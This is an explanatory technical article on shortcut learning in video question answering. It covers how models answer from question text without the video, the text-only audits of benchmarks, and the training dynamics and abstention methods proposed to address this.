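# Shortcut learning in video question answering, and training models to admit ignorance

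## What is video question answering, and what is a shortcut in it?

Video question answering (VideoQA) is the task of answering natural-language questions about a video. The model's answer may be a single word, a short phrase or one of several listed options. Some questions, such as "What color is the dog?", require only recognition. Others require working out the order of events or why something happened. In their survey *Video Question Answering*, Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2022) call the first kind factoid questions and the second kind inference questions.

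A model is shown a video of a baby crawling across a rug and asked, "What is the baby doing?" It answers "crying" because that is the usual answer to the question in its training data. It would have given the same answer for a video of a baby asleep, or for no video at all. The question and the answer "crying" come from *Admitting Ignorance Helps the Video Question Answering Models to Answer* by Li, Drummond and colleagues (2025). They train models to answer "not given" or "unknown" when a question does not fit its video, and they report that the models then do better on questions that do fit.

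### Answer formats

In the multiple-choice format the model gets a few candidate answers, typically four or five, along with the video and the question. For the baby they might be "crying", "crawling", "sleeping", "eating" and "waving". The usual approach, as Li and colleagues describe it, is to feed the model the video $V$, the question $Q$ and one option $a_i$ at a time, and to have it produce a score $s(a_i)$ for that option. The softmax function turns the scores of all $N$ options into probabilities:

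$$p(a_i \mid V, Q) = \frac{e^{s(a_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(a_j)}}$$

The option with the highest probability is the model's answer. During training, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(a^* \mid V, Q)$$

Suppose the model scores "crying" at 2 and the other four options at 0. Softmax then gives "crying" a probability of 0.65 and each of the others about 0.09. The loss is 0.43 if the baby is crying and 2.43 if it is crawling. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so a model that uses the baby's face and a model that uses the word "baby" incur the same loss if they give "crying" the same probability.

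Older datasets also have a format called "open-ended", in which the model picks from a fixed pool of answers that is the same for every question. The name is misleading because a model can't answer "crawling" if that word isn't in the pool. *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022), a survey of models that learn from images and text together, describes building such a pool first as the common practice. In many of the datasets, each answer is a single word. The model now takes only $V$ and $Q$ and outputs one score for every answer in the pool. The softmax and loss are as before, except that the sum runs over the whole pool.

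The third format is free text, the only one that is open-ended in the ordinary sense. The model writes its answer word by word, choosing each word based on the video, the question and the words so far. Training applies the cross-entropy loss to each word.

Grading is simple for the first two formats. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the correct one. Free-text answers need a more lenient measure, since "infant crawls" and "crawling" should both pass. One older measure, WUPS, uses a dictionary of word meanings to score how close two words are. It matches each word of one answer to its nearest word in the other, multiplies the similarities, does the same in the opposite direction and keeps the lower result. WUPS penalizes near misses heavily. In an example from *NExT-QA* (Xiao, Shang and colleagues, 2021), an adult follows a baby who has started to crawl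 away; the answer "follow baby" scores 100 and "push the baby" scores 13.

The answer format matters for shortcuts. Options make grading easy, but Xiao and colleagues warn that they also let a model learn what separates right options from wrong ones, especially when the wrong ones are weak. Options also make random guessing more successful. In *TGIF-QA* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2017), it succeeds 20% of the time with five options and 0.06% with a fixed pool of answers.

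Four of the older datasets come up repeatedly in work on this problem:

- TGIF-QA has 165,165 question-answer pairs on 71,741 animated GIFs of about three seconds each. Its questions about repeated actions (TGIF-Action) and about what comes before or after something (TGIF-Transition) follow templates and offer five options, while TGIF-FrameQA uses a fixed pool for questions that a single frame can settle.
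- MSVD-QA has 50,505 pairs on 1,970 short clips, all with answers from a fixed pool; software generated the questions from written descriptions of the clips.
- MSRVTT-QA follows the same recipe on a larger scale, with about 244,000 pairs on 10,000 clips, and in both datasets, as *Hierarchical Object-oriented Spatio-Temporal Reasoning for Video Question Answering* (2021) lists them, the questions begin with what, who, how, when or where.
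- NExT-QA has about 52,000 pairs on 5,440 videos averaging 44 seconds. People wrote its questions, nearly half of them about causes, and it comes in both a five-option and a free-text version.

### The parts of a model

Li and colleagues divide a typical VideoQA model into four parts. A video encoder $E_V$ turns the frames into numerical representations, $R_V = E_V(V)$. A question encoder does the same for the words, $R_Q = E_Q(Q)$. An interaction module $H$ combines the two into a fused representation, $R = H(R_V, R_Q)$. An answer predictor $F$ then produces the probabilities:

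$$p(a \mid V, Q) = F(R, R_V, R_Q)$$

In the last line of this formulation, the predictor $F$ receives the question's representation directly as well as the fused one, so it can answer from the question without using the video. Removing $R_Q$ from $F$'s inputs would not prevent this, because $H$ could pass the question along and discard the frames.

The components used for the four parts have changed a good deal. The model that Jang and colleagues built for TGIF-QA took one frame in every four and ran two pretrained networks over them, one for appearance and one for motion. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, then processed the results. A second LSTM processed the question, starting from the first one's final memory. In the basic version, the interaction module did nothing more than pass on this memory. The fuller versions added attention,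 a mechanism that weights some frames or regions more heavily than others. InternVideo, the model on which Li and colleagues mainly test their method, has the same four parts, but its developers trained it on a large amount of video and text before anyone tuned it for question answering.

Video-text alignment has to happen in the interaction module. Alignment is how well a model matches the words of a question to the right content in the video, here "the baby" to the small figure on the rug. A model that cannot find the baby still has to output something, and Li and colleagues suspect that poor alignment is one reason models guess.

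A video language model is a language model that also receives encoded video frames and answers in text. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design, in which a visual encoder processes the sequence of frames and a projector maps the result into the language model's token space. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which the model handles text. The language model receives the projector's output alongside the tokens of the question and generates a reply one token at a time. Developers train such a system in two stages, first to align the projected frames with language, then on instructions and questions.

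A video language model has no separate question encoder or answer predictor, and no fixed pool of answers. For a multiple-choice question, the user writes the options into the prompt. More important for shortcuts, the language model has already learned from an enormous body of text before it receives any video. It therefore starts with expectations about babies, whereas the older models picked up most of theirs from a VideoQA dataset.

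### Shortcuts and text-only accuracy

The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images with the same layout almost without error. When the experimenters move the shapes around, its accuracy falls to chance because it learned to classify them by position, whereas a person would use shape.

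If the test images have the same layout as the training images, test scores can't show which rule the network uses. Most benchmarks have this problem because their makers split one collection at random into training and test sets. Telling the two rules apart requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the test data.

In VideoQA, a shortcut is, more narrowly, a rule that predicts the answer without using the video and works on the training data but may fail on other data. An example is "If the question is what the baby is doing, answer 'crying'." Such a rule relies on a spurious question-answer correlation, which is a statistical link between the wording of questions (or options) and answers that does not depend on what the video shows. The correlation exists in the dataset whether or not a model relies on it.

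The simplest check for shortcuts is to withhold the video and measure text-only accuracy, the share of questions a model still answers correctly. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call questions that a model answers correctly this way "text-only answerable", and report that they make up 40 to 60% of the questions in commonly used long-video benchmarks. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about clips of dementia care, adds the video-dependence gain, which is a model's best accuracy with frames minus its accuracy without them.

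Researchers measure text-only accuracy in two ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Some test a finished model without the video to see what it can already guess. Others train a model on questions and answers alone, as Xiao and colleagues did with their BlindQA baseline, to see how much a model can learn from the wording of that dataset.

Neither text-only accuracy nor the video-dependence gain shows whether a model ignores the video when it has one. A model that can guess "crying" from the text alone may still check the frames. The question then raises its text-only accuracy and adds nothing to its video-dependence gain, even though the model used the video to answer it.

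A model's errors reveal more about shortcuts than its correct answers do. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020), which studies questions about still images, counts a model as biased when it wrongly gives an answer that it predicts often but that is rarely correct in that context. It counts a model as reasoning when it correctly gives an answer that is rare both in the data and among the model's predictions. By that standard, answering "crying" for a crying baby doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut, but answering "crying" for babies who mostly crawl is evidence that it did.

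### Background knowledge

Guessing an answer correctly from text is not always a fault. One question that Zhang and colleagues found in a training set asks what a person relies on for support while descending a cliffside. Anyone who knows a little about climbing can answer "a rope", and that knowledge of the world will apply equally well to new videos. Another question asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and its wording gives away the answer, "It becomes more colorful". What a model learns from the habits of one dataset's question writers may be useless elsewhere.

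Probability theory gives the distinction a cleaner form. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid V, Q) \propto p(V \mid a, Q)\, p(a \mid Q)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the video, and the second is what one should expect before watching. A good answerer uses both, and goes wrong if it ignores the video or if its expectations match the training set instead of the world. The baby example involves both errors. Babies do cry, so "crying" is a sensible first guess for a person too. But how often it is the right answer in a dataset depends on which clips the makers collected and how someone described them, and even with a perfectly calibrated expectation, one has to watch the video to know what this baby is doing.

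Definitions of a shortcut vary. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, count any pattern that makes the visual input redundant, whatever its origin, and divide shortcuts into knowledge-based and statistical ones. This broad definition is reasonable for auditing benchmarks, which is their aim, because a question about the height of a refrigerator is a poor test of vision if a model can answer it from memory. A narrower definition, covering only the dataset's own regularities, is more useful for predicting how a model will do on new videos, because only those regularities can be expected to stop holding.

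Brown and colleagues also offer a way to distinguish prior knowledge from patterns that a model can learn from the benchmark itself. They test a language model on a benchmark's questions without giving it the images or video. Then they train it on the text of four fifths of the questions, with answers, and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question has been tested. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", training adds 17.9 points. On MMMU, a set of knowledge-heavy questions about images, training adds nothing, although GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. VSI-Bench therefore contains patterns that a model can learn from the text alone, while MMMU rewards prior knowledge.

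The separation is rough because some of what a model learns from question text is also true outside the benchmark. For example, dishwashers vary little in size, so a model that learns their typical size from VSI-Bench questions has learned something true of dishwashers in general. Small gains also mean little, since the same procedure added 5.4 points on a benchmark whose makers had selected questions to require the image.

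### Abstention

A model without usable evidence could also decline to answer, which is called abstention or, in several papers, refusal. If the video shows an empty street, the right response to "What is the baby doing?" is "not given", and "crying" is wrong however common that answer is. Yoon and colleagues give a similar example, a question about a cat's breed in a video with no cat. Declining a question that the video does answer is also an error, called a false refusal.

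Most research on abstention aims to make models more reliable by having them decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. Li and colleagues instead have models abstain during training to improve video-text alignment, and with it accuracy on ordinary questions, where "not given" is never the correct answer.

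## How many questions can models answer without the video?

Zhang and colleagues found in April 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answers about 60% of the questions in three widely used video benchmarks without seeing any video. Random guessing would score between 10% and 25%. Models were already scoring far above chance from text alone before video language models existed. These scores have several causes, and not all of them are flaws in the questions.

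### Tests before 2026

In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, and trained it further on only the questions and answer options from two datasets. MovieQA has about 15,000 questions about films, and TVQA has about 153,000 about clips from television series. Each question has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%. RoBERTa reached 37.3% on MovieQA and 48.9% on TVQA. The best models of the time, which also had the video and its subtitles, reached 48.9% on MovieQA and 72.4% on TVQA.

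Most of the text-only score came from the answer options. Given only the options, RoBERTa still reached 34.2% on MovieQA and 46.6% on TVQA. Part of what it learned was the style of individual question writers. Yang and colleagues held out each of TVQA's top ten writers in turn, training the model on questions by the other nine and testing it on questions by the one held out. It had scored 50.6% when the same people wrote the training and test questions. It scored lower for nine of the ten held-out writers, by as much as 20.6 points.

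They also trained the model on one dataset and tested it on the other. It got 31.2% on TVQA after training on MovieQA, and 33.5% on MovieQA after training on TVQA. Both scores are well above the 20% expected by chance, so their conclusion that what the model learned does not transfer seems too strong. On MovieQA, the model trained on TVQA kept about three quarters of the advantage over chance that it got from training on MovieQA. Some of what transfers is probably common sense, and some may be mistakes that people make in any dataset when they write wrong options.

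*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared three models on NExT-QA, which also has five options per question. A text-only model reached 49.3%, and a model given only the middle frame of each video reached 60.6%. The best video model in this comparison, given 32 frames, reached 63.2%, which is 2.6 points higher than the single-frame model.

The text-only model and the video model were both right on about 42% of the questions, which is two thirds of the questions the video model got right. This overlap is weak evidence of a shortcut, because two models with these scores would both be right on 31% of the questions even if their successes were unrelated, and any two models tend to find the same questions easy.

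The two models chose the same option on 62.5% of all questions. Both were right on 42%, so they chose the same wrong option on about 21%. The video model was wrong on 37% of the questions, which means that more than half of its errors matched those of the model with no video. One question asks why there was torn wrapping paper on the floor near a sofa. The video shows a boy unwrapping a present and throwing the paper there, but all three models answered that a man had torn it. Agreement on this scale is hard to explain unless the video model relied mainly on the text for many of its answers, although some of it could arise because a tempting wrong option can also fool a model that uses the video, and because both models used RoBERTa to process the text.

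### The audit of April 2026

Zhang and colleagues gave each model the question and the options and told it to choose the most likely answer from knowledge and common sense. They did not train the models on the benchmarks. VideoMME is a general test of perception and reasoning, while VideoMMMU and MMVU test specialist and college-level subjects. The scores are the percentages of questions answered correctly without the video.

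| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2 | 37.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 | 44.3 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |

Language models that have never processed an image do about as well as some of these models. GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.0% on VideoMME from the text alone, while Video-LLaVA, an early video language model, scored 39.9% with the video.

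VideoMME's questions were meant to require the video, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 41.4% of them correctly without it when Zhang and colleagues told it not to refuse. The VideoMME paper had reported a score below 15% without the video and took this as a sign that the questions required it. Zhang and colleagues found that this score was worse than guessing because the model had mostly been refusing to answer. A text-only score therefore depends on how readily a model guesses as well as on how much the text reveals about the answer.

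They sort the questions that models can answer from text into four kinds:

- The wording gives the answer away. One VideoMME question about Spider-Man has vague options such as "under a car" and "in a factory", and one very specific option about a Spider-Man with four robotic arms. The specific one is correct.
- Outside knowledge is enough. Asked which item is not in a makeup bag, a model can pick the sleep mask over the freckle pen, the sponge and the lip balm.
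- The wrong options are implausible. A question asks where someone is pouring cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok.
- The model imagines a typical video and happens to be right. Asked what a cat is doing, it answers that the cat is grooming itself.

The baby who is "crying" is an example of the last kind. The categories overlap, since ruling out the floor takes some knowledge of kitchens. Outside knowledge is the most common kind in VideoMMMU and MMVU, as expected for tests of academic subjects.

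The scores in the table overstate how many questions the text gives away, because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions from the text and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its text-only accuracy $A$ is then

$$A = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME, $k$ is $(0.582 - 0.25)/0.75$, or 44%. For GPT-5-mini it is 27%. These figures are rough because real models don't guess uniformly, but they estimate the leak better than the raw accuracies of 58% and 45%.

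For an example of the video-dependence gain, take Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that scores 62.3% on VideoMME with 64 frames and 39.2% with none:

$$62.3 - 39.2 = 23.1$$

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the performance on these benchmarks to language. This model scores 39.2 from the text alone, which is 63% of the 62.3 it scores with the video. But random guessing accounts for 25 of those 39.2 points, so the text adds only 14.2 points over chance, while the video adds another 23.1. On MMVU, the text adds 28.8 points over chance and the video adds only 14.0.

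The gain is also a net figure, because adding the video can turn right answers into wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got at least 23.1% of the VideoMME questions right only when it had the video. The true share could be as high as 60.8%, the share of questions it missed without the video. Narrowing this range requires comparing the answers with and without the video question by question.

Text-only scores tend to rise as models improve. Without video, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scores an average of 8.9 points higher than the 7-billion version across the three benchmarks. A benchmark that was hard to answer from text alone when it came out may become easier for later models.

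### Later models and benchmarks

The highest text-only scores are on *DementiaCare-Bench*, the set of questions about dementia care published in September 2026. Four leading models score between 82 and 85% from the text alone, and adding video frames changes their scores by −1.8 to +0.3 points. The two models that gain the most from frames, 12.5 and 6.7 points, have the lowest text-only scores.

*Video-Index* (2026), an October audit of existing benchmarks, compares accuracy with no frames, one frame and 32 frames. On VideoMME, accuracy is 56.7, 56.7 and 70.2%, so one frame adds nothing and 32 frames add 13.5 points. On its successor, Video-MME-v2, accuracy is 29.3, 28.0 and 36.4%. Accuracy without the video is much lower on the newer benchmark, but so is accuracy with it.

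A near-zero gain from adding frames can have two opposite causes. On *DementiaCare-Bench*, the strongest models hardly need the video. On MMSI-Video-Bench, another benchmark in *Video-Index*, models can answer few of the questions from the text alone, and frames don't help: accuracy is 28.7% with no frames and 28.3% with 32. *DementiaCare-Bench* therefore seems to be a bad test of video understanding, while MMSI-Video-Bench may just be a hard one.

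*HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026), also from October, has questions about surgical videos, which are further from everyday knowledge. On the questions about video segments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.4% with no images, while ten models given the video averaged 41.7%. Five of the ten scored within 6 points of the text-only baseline. Those five may still have made substantial use of the video, because GPT-5.6 Sol may be better than they are at guessing from text. Measuring how much the video helps a model requires testing that same model with and without it.

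In November, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reported text-only scores above chance on all six benchmarks it examined. The margin was 27.6 points on EgoSchema, 20.3 on NExT-QA and 6.2 on Perception Test, the lowest of the six. Replacing each video with a black screen of the same length gave nearly the same results as providing no video, so the high scores do not depend on telling the model that the video is missing. The paper also reported that on QBench-Video, the official scoring script gave one text-only run 17.3%, while a more tolerant script gave it 50.8%. Most of the model's answers were a letter in parentheses, which the official script does not accept.

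### How options give the answer away

*Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about very brief events, has both multiple-choice and free-text questions. Without the video, six models got only 1.3 to 11.0% of the free-text questions right. They did better on the multiple-choice questions, even though an answer counted only if the model chose it in every order of the options tested. Options show a model the possible answers, so it can discard the unlikely ones.

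How well a model can answer from the options alone depends on whether it has trained on the dataset. After training on TVQA, RoBERTa did almost as well with only the options as with the questions and options together. The models in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* fell to about chance without the question. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but a natural explanation is that a model new to a benchmark has to reason from the question to a plausible option, while a model that has trained on it can also learn what its correct options look like.

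The diagnostic that Brown and colleagues call training on the test set separates these two sources. Their language model, Qwen2-7B, gets a score $s_0(x)$ on each question $x$ before training and a score $s(x)$ after training on the other parts of the benchmark. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. What training adds is the average difference over all $n$ questions:

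$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(s(x) - s_0(x)\big)$$

The average score rises from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, which uses images. One reason is that books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that ask whether a set of books or another object is closer. Testing a model on text alone, without training it first, can miss such patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scores about 25 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and about 24 on MMStar, an image benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that could be answered from the text. Training raises the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4.

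On VideoMME, training adds only 4.1 points, from 29.2 to 33.4. Frontier models' high text-only scores on VideoMME therefore probably come more from knowledge and elimination than from statistical quirks of the benchmark, but a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B misses.

Brown and colleagues also used such patterns to clean up VSI-Bench. Their hand-written filters removed 54% of its questions, mainly those with a predictable answer. They tested the filtered benchmark on a LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on similar questions. That training had raised the model's text-only score almost as much as its score with video. Filtering lowered the text-only score from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. The gain from video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

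Another remedy is to keep every question and replace the wrong options. In *Commonsense Video Question Answering through Video-Grounded Entailment Tree Reasoning* (2025), the language model LLaMA-3 receives a question and its correct answer and writes four new wrong options. The prompt specifies options of similar length and complexity that common sense can't rule out. For a question about what a girl in brown did after another girl pointed somewhere, the correct answer is that she swung her arms, and the new wrong options include nodding her head and raising her eyebrows.

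Three video language models then took both versions of the test, with the video:

| Model | NExT-QA, original options | NExT-QA, rewritten options |
|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 59.5% | 45.4% |
| Video-LLaVA | 58.2% | 51.1% |
| VideoLLaMA | 57.8% | 41.4% |

These models had the video in both cases and only the wrong options changed, so the old ones must have been helping them. But the drop of 7 to 16 points doesn't measure shortcut use alone. Telling a nod from a swing of the arms takes finer perception than ruling out an absurd option, so a model with no shortcuts would probably lose points too. LLaMA-3 also wrote the new options without the video, so some of them may be true of the clip, as when the girl might also have nodded.

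*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text options with pieces of video. In one task, a model receives a clip and is asked what happens before or after a given action, such as someone standing up. In the visual version, it picks from four sequences of frames. One is correct, one is the correct sequence played backwards, one is a shuffled set of frames, and one shows what happens before the action instead of after, or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.9% with text options and 30.0% with visual ones, where chance is 25%.

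The 44-point drop does not prove that the model had been relying on the text, because the experiment does not isolate language shortcuts, which Chakraborty and colleagues say they do not directly tackle. The visual version is also harder, since the model has to compare several sets of frames and notice when one runs backwards. People scored only 44% on it. Harder text options barely changed Gemini's score (71.5%), so the easy distractors in the text version do not explain the gap. In a second task, predicting how a stack of blocks will move, the effect went the other way, and Gemini fell from 69.6% with visual options to 45.1% with written captions. The format of the options clearly has a large effect on scores. Measuring how much of the 73.9% came from the text alone would require running the text version without the video.

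### Does a correct blind answer mean the model ignored the video?

Researchers first used text to study whether models ignore input they can do without. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models that see only the second sentence do much better than chance, because the habits of the people who wrote the examples left cues to the label. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests this directly, using examples that a model could label correctly from the second sentence alone and editing the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model trained on both sentences could still use the edited sentence to override the cue.

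Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test, with more mixed results, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of a random other example and counted how often the model changed its answer. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, models that saw only the second sentence scored up to 61.7%, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Models trained on both sentences changed their answer only 47 to 82% of the time when the first sentence was replaced, so many of them relied on the shortcut. On three reading comprehension datasets, models given partial input were even further above their baseline, yet models trained on the full input changed their answer more than 95% of the time. A high score on partial input therefore doesn't show how much a model trained on the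 full input relies on a shortcut.

The same test on questions about still images gives results in between. BLIP, a model for images and text, changed its answer for 65.1% of the questions when Elazar and colleagues swapped the image, and for 89.6% when they swapped the question. Keeping the same answer after an image swap is not always a failure, because the old answer sometimes fits the new image. In a hand check of 25 such swaps, the old answer fit in 4, mostly where it was "no".

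In *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, Xiao and colleagues tested FrozenBiLM, the strongest existing model in their comparison, on NExT-QA questions that depend on a particular moment in the video. It scored 69.1% with the video, while its text-only counterpart scored 56.7%. FrozenBiLM also got 47.6% of the questions that the text-only model missed, so it was using the video and not only the text. But it scored 68.2% with only frames from outside the moment that holds the answer and 68.5% with only frames from inside it, so it made almost no difference whether the frames showed the event in question.

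## Why does training teach models to answer from the question?

Given the question "What is the baby doing?", a model can lower its training loss by learning what a crying baby looks like, or by learning that the answer is usually "crying". Li and colleagues argue that training favors the second. Linking the words of a question to an answer is easier to learn than using the video to find it. And as long as a model is poor at matching words to frames, it can predict the answer better from the question than from the video.

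They draw the argument as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its four nodes are the video $V$, the question $Q$, a joint feature $C$ and the answer $A$:

$$V \rightarrow C \leftarrow Q, \qquad C \rightarrow A, \qquad Q \dashrightarrow A$$

The video and the question together produce the joint feature, which contains whatever in the video is relevant to the question (here, the baby and its movements). The joint feature produces the answer. The dashed arrow is the spurious link straight from the question to the answer. Earlier methods altered the videos to deal with a similar link from the video to the answer, but Li and colleagues object that this leaves the link from the question in place.

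The dashed arrow from $Q$ to $A$ represents a correlation created by how people chose the clips and wrote the questions. Asking what a baby is doing doesn't make it cry, so a stricter graph would show those choices as a common cause of $Q$ and $A$. The arrow still describes the model accurately, because the answer predictor can use the question without using the video.

Li and colleagues say a model might follow this arrow and guess "crying" because the dataset may contain a strong correlation or because the model may have trouble finding the baby. A small calculation shows how these two causes can combine.

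### A worked example

Suppose that "crying" is the answer to 70% of the baby questions in a training set and "laughing" is the answer to the other 30%. The model gets a signal from the video, either "crying" or "laughing", which is right with probability $r$ whatever the baby is doing. When the signal is "laughing", Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{laughing} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.3\,r}{0.3\,r + 0.7\,(1-r)}$$

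If the signal is right 60% of the time, the probability of "laughing" is 0.18/0.46, or 39%, so the best answer is still "crying" even though the video points to "laughing". If the signal is right 90% of the time, the probability is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, and the best answer is "laughing". The best answer changes at $r = 0.7$, where the video becomes more reliable than the guess.

Now reverse the proportions at test time, so that 70% of the babies are laughing. The model keeps the expectations it learned in training.

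| What the model uses | Lowest average training loss | Accuracy, training proportions | Accuracy, reversed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.611 | 70% | 30% |
| Question and a 60% signal | 0.594 | 70% | 30% |
| Question and a 90% signal | 0.295 | 90% | 90% |

With the 60% signal, the model always answers "crying", so its accuracy drops from 70% to 30% after the reversal. Repeating the signal would have scored 60% in both settings. On a test set with the training proportions, always answering "crying" would therefore have scored higher, even though it fails after the reversal.

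With the 90% signal, accuracy holds up after the reversal, but the model's probabilities no longer match how often its answers are right. When the signal is "crying", the model gives that answer a probability of 95%, but after the reversal the answer is right only 79% of the time.

Even the weak signal in the table lowers the loss a little, from 0.611 to 0.594, and a better signal would lower it much further. A model that minimized the loss would therefore use the video as well as it could. The loss does reward shortcuts, but that isn't enough to explain why a model would rely on one. The explanation also has to show that training stops short of the better solution, which the ease of learning from the question helps explain.

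### Unequal learning speeds

Training changes a model's weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct answer's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. Once the model has learned from the questions that "crying" is right with frequency $q$, the average size over all baby questions is

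$$q(1-q) + (1-q)\,q = 2q(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is 0.5, at 0.7 it is 0.42, and at 0.95 it is 0.095. A mild correlation leaves plenty of error for learning about the video, but if the model picks up a strong correlation first, most of that error is gone and the model learns from the video more slowly.

Studies of networks with several modalities (types of input, such as images, sound and text) have found effects of this kind. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognize human actions in Kinetics, a collection of 260,000 videos. A network given only the frames reached 72.6% accuracy. One given the frames and sound reached 71.4%, and one given the frames, sound and a measure of motion between frames reached 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the first by giving the extra inputs no weight, but training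 didn't find that solution.

Wang and colleagues found that the joint networks did better than the frames-only network on the training videos and worse on new ones. Modalities also differed in how soon they overfitted, that is, learned patterns that hold only in the training data. Sound overfitted most and frames least. Their remedy gives each modality its own loss, with a weight

$$w_k \propto \frac{G_k}{O_k^2}$$

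where $G_k$ is how much the loss on held-out data falls over a stretch of training, and $O_k$ is how much the gap between held-out and training loss grows. With weights that they updated during training, the network with frames and sound reached 75.8%.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) state the speed argument more directly in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. Their greedy learner hypothesis holds that a network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. They measured reliance by cutting off one modality inside a trained network and recording the share of accuracy lost. In a network that recognized hand gestures from color and depth images, cutting off depth reduced accuracy by 63%, while cutting off color reduced it by 1%. Balancing the learning speeds improved results on new data in three datasets.

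*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that joint training can leave a modality unlearned. It analyzes a simple network that encodes two modalities separately and adds the results. Each modality is usually enough to identify the class but sometimes too weak. Gradient descent on both together learns only some of the modalities well, whereas a network trained on either one alone learns it properly. In this setting, joint training favors the modality that happens to fit the random starting weights better. The proof therefore supports competition between modalities, but not the claim that models rely on the question because it is easier to learn from.

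None of these experiments involved questions about videos. In action recognition, either input alone may be enough, but answering a question about a video requires knowing the question. The networks also learned their modalities together, whereas most current VideoQA models use pretrained encoders, and Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude such models.

Later work looks at what a network has already learned when joint training begins. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) finds that a network learns much faster from sound than from images, and that the length of separate training before joint training strongly affects the balance between the two. Its method pauses the dominant modality. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) had already warned that pretraining on text and adding vision later could prevent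 a network from learning what the two inputs convey only in combination. Its experiments used pairs and sets of images, so the claim about text was an extrapolation.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, tests how the order of training on text and still images affects a model. The researchers took language models trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text, then trained each on the same additional 200 billion tokens, half text and half image data. The more text a model had trained on beforehand, the less its text positions attended to the image and the weaker the activity in its image-specific layers. The paper calls this "vision laziness".

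In a companion experiment, models that began with a longer text-only phase also scored lower on most kinds of questions about images, but the total training budget was fixed, so those models had trained on fewer images. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data from the start improved the answers, so language knowledge is not harmful in itself. If the result carries over to video, the problem is training models on language first and vision afterward, as developers do with most video language models.

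Later training stages may add to the problem. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, trace the neglect of images to instruction tuning and to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They find that both often improve a model's handling of text before its handling of images. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that one finished model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives text tokens about 2.5 times the raw attention score of image tokens when it begins an answer. But attention is a weak guide to influence, since a few image tokens can be enough to determine the answer. Long et al. (2026), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, measure influence more closely by looking for the layer at which an image begins to change a model's internal representations. They found such a layer in all ten models they tested, and the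 amount of change after it predicted how strongly a model relied on language.

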